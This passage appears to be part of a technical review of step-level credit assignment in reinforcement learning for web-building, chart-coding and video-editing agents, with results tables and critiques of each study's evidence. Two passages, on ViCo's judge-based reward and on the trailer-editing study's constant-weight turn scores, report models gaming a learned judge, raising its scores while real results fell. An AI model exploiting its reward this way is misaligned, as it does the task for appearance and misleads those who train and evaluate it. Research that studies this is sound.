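With stage credit, 53 sites started instead of 44. If the extra nine were about as good as the rest, they would add nearly 11 points, more than the whole 9.8-point gap. Sites that started were no better on average. The extra nine may be harder than the others, which would hide some improvement. Comparing only the sites that both models delivered would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

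More working sites are still a benefit, and the increase is plausible because a model that learns to get a page working early is less likely to reach the two-hour limit with nothing that runs. But a gain of nine sites out of 66 is not far beyond chance, and the comparison seems to rest on one training run for each version.

The researchers also did not try shuffling the credit among stages. *RIPPLE* (2026), which trains models for ordinary programming tasks, includes such controls. Models trained with credit matched to the right stage solved 57.3% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 54.9% and 55.2% for two controls that placed the credit without regard to stage. This suggests that matching credit to stages can help by itself, though only by two or three points.

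Delivery matters less on Webdev-Bench, the researchers' own set of 40 projects. In each project, the user reveals four or five requirements one at a time, and a final check tests whether later work has broken earlier features. Training raised the share of requirements met from 64.8% to 72.8%, while delivery rose only from 95% to 100%. The extra deliveries account for perhaps three or four of the eight points. The rest could come from any part of the training, because this test doesn't include a model trained without stage credit. When people compared screenshots of the finished projects, they preferred the trained model's 13 times and the original model's 10 times, with 17 ties.

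### Paying for the state of the site

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the reward for each step is the sum of two grades. After each step, a vision-language model grades a screenshot of the site from 0 to 5. Once the site looks good enough, a testing agent also tries its functions, and the result gets a grade from 1 to 5. GRPO then compares the step's reward with the rewards of all steps in all five rollouts for the same request.

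This rewards a step for everything on the site, including the work of earlier steps. Suppose a site scores 5, then 8, then 7 because the third step damages it. Comparing the three steps with each other gives them advantages of −1.34, 1.07 and 0.27. Training would make the damaging step more likely and the step that built the first version less likely. WebCoder's use of changes in progress was meant to avoid this.

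The method still did better than a reward for the final result. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on WebGen-Bench:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.9 |
| Best step's reward applied to the whole rollout | 42.5 |
| Each step's own reward | 45.4 |
| Each step's reward plus those of later steps | 38.7 |

All three kinds of reinforcement learning use the same grades, so the comparison isolates the effect of how each method assigns credit. The lead of 2.9 points is about 19 of the benchmark's 647 tests, which could be due to chance. In the bottom row, adding up the rewards of later steps removed all of the gain from reinforcement learning, perhaps because a step's credit then depends on how many steps follow it. Summing step scores caused similar problems in mathematics.

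People who checked the grades agreed with about 95% of those for screenshots and 91% of those for the testing agent. They saw each grade before judging for themselves, which probably made them more likely to agree.

### Separating the critique from the revision

Chart models that revise their work alternate between writing a critique of how their rendering compares with the target and writing new code. If the reward comes only at the end, a good critique gets the same credit as the careless code that follows it.

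*ViCo* separates them with two counterfactual baselines, following the method that COMA uses for teams of agents. To judge the code, it keeps the critique fixed, samples eight alternative programs and subtracts their average value from that of the actual program. To judge the critique, it samples eight more programs without any critique:

$$A_{\text{code}} = Q(\text{actual code}) - \overline{Q}(\text{with critique}), \qquad A_{\text{critique}} = \overline{Q}(\text{with critique}) - \overline{Q}(\text{without critique})$$

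$Q$ is the reward, or before the last round a network's prediction of it, and a bar marks an average over the samples.

Suppose the legend covers a line and the critique points this out. Programs written with that critique average 0.70, those written without it average 0.60, and the program the model actually wrote scores 0.65. The critique gets +0.10 (0.70 − 0.60) and the code gets −0.05 (0.65 − 0.70), so training makes the critique more likely and the code less likely.

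The baseline for critiques has the same weakness as removal scores for single elements. A poor critique gets a positive advantage as long as it is better than none, even if the model usually writes better ones. Comparing it with eight other critiques would avoid this but would take 64 extra programs per round instead of 16. But the published objective doesn't train the first draft, so the model can't gain by writing a bad draft and then improving it, a problem that arose when Tang and colleagues gave a bonus for improvement.

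The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate its own successful revisions, which they found by search. They then continued with different kinds of reinforcement learning:

| Training | RealChart2Code: programs that run (%) | ChartMimic: programs that run (%) | ChartMimic: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 96.5 | 94.2 | 77.1 |
| GRPO with a final reward | 49.7 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
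| PPO with a final reward | 57.1 | 89.4 | 77.1 |
| Both counterfactual baselines | 98.8 | 99.2 | 81.5 |

The two runs with a final reward are poor baselines, because both left the model much worse at writing code that runs. Before this training, about 87% of the model's code ran on RealChart2Code. A final reward doesn't have to cause such damage, since Tang and colleagues got their best results by rewarding only the final revision.

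The results therefore show that the baselines kept this particular training stable, but give little indication of how much they would add to a final reward that worked. Removing only the baseline for critiques was almost as harmful as removing both, leaving 49.0% of programs running on RealChart2Code. The gain over imitation is more useful but also uncertain. The paper gives the ChartMimic score after imitation as 77.1 in one table and 72.8 in another, so reinforcement learning added either 4.4 or 8.7 points. Training the 8B model took 25.6 hours, compared with 18.8 for PPO.

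Separate credit for each step did not protect the model from a bad reward. The standard reward compares the text, layout, style and colours of the two charts. When the researchers replaced it with grades from Qwen3-VL-8B, the reward soon approached its maximum while independent scores stayed low. The final ChartMimic score was 72.3.

### Letting the step scores fade

Whether step scores are worth having may depend on the length of the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. Three of the four kinds of task involve choosing shots, ordering them and setting their cuts. The fourth, Fine Cut, involves adding sound and transitions. The untrained model takes 87 turns on average for Fine Cut, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

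One judge model scored each turn, and the method calculated a turn advantage by comparing that score with those for the same turn number in other rollouts. The final reward came from rules and a different judge model. The researchers multiplied the turn advantage by 0.5 and added it to the advantage from the final reward. One version kept this weight constant for all 50 updates, while another gradually reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

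| Training | Fine Cut score | Score over all tasks | Rollouts that ran out of budget (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3 |
| Turn scores with constant weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1 |
| Turn scores that fade out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2 |

When the turn scores had a constant weight, they kept rising while the final results got worse. The model had learned to inspect more frames and call more tools, which the judge scored highly, but it often ran out of budget before submitting a result. Fading out the turn scores kept much of the careful inspection, and the model learned from the final reward to finish. The researchers chose when to fade them after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong, so another task might need a different schedule.

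Nearly all of the gain over a final reward came from Fine Cut. The fading scores also helped with ordering shots but made little difference on the other two tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gained most because long rollouts mix good and bad turns. In the untrained model's Fine Cut rollouts, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, while on the shorter tasks at most 12% were bad. When few turns in a rollout are bad, giving them all the same advantage does little harm.
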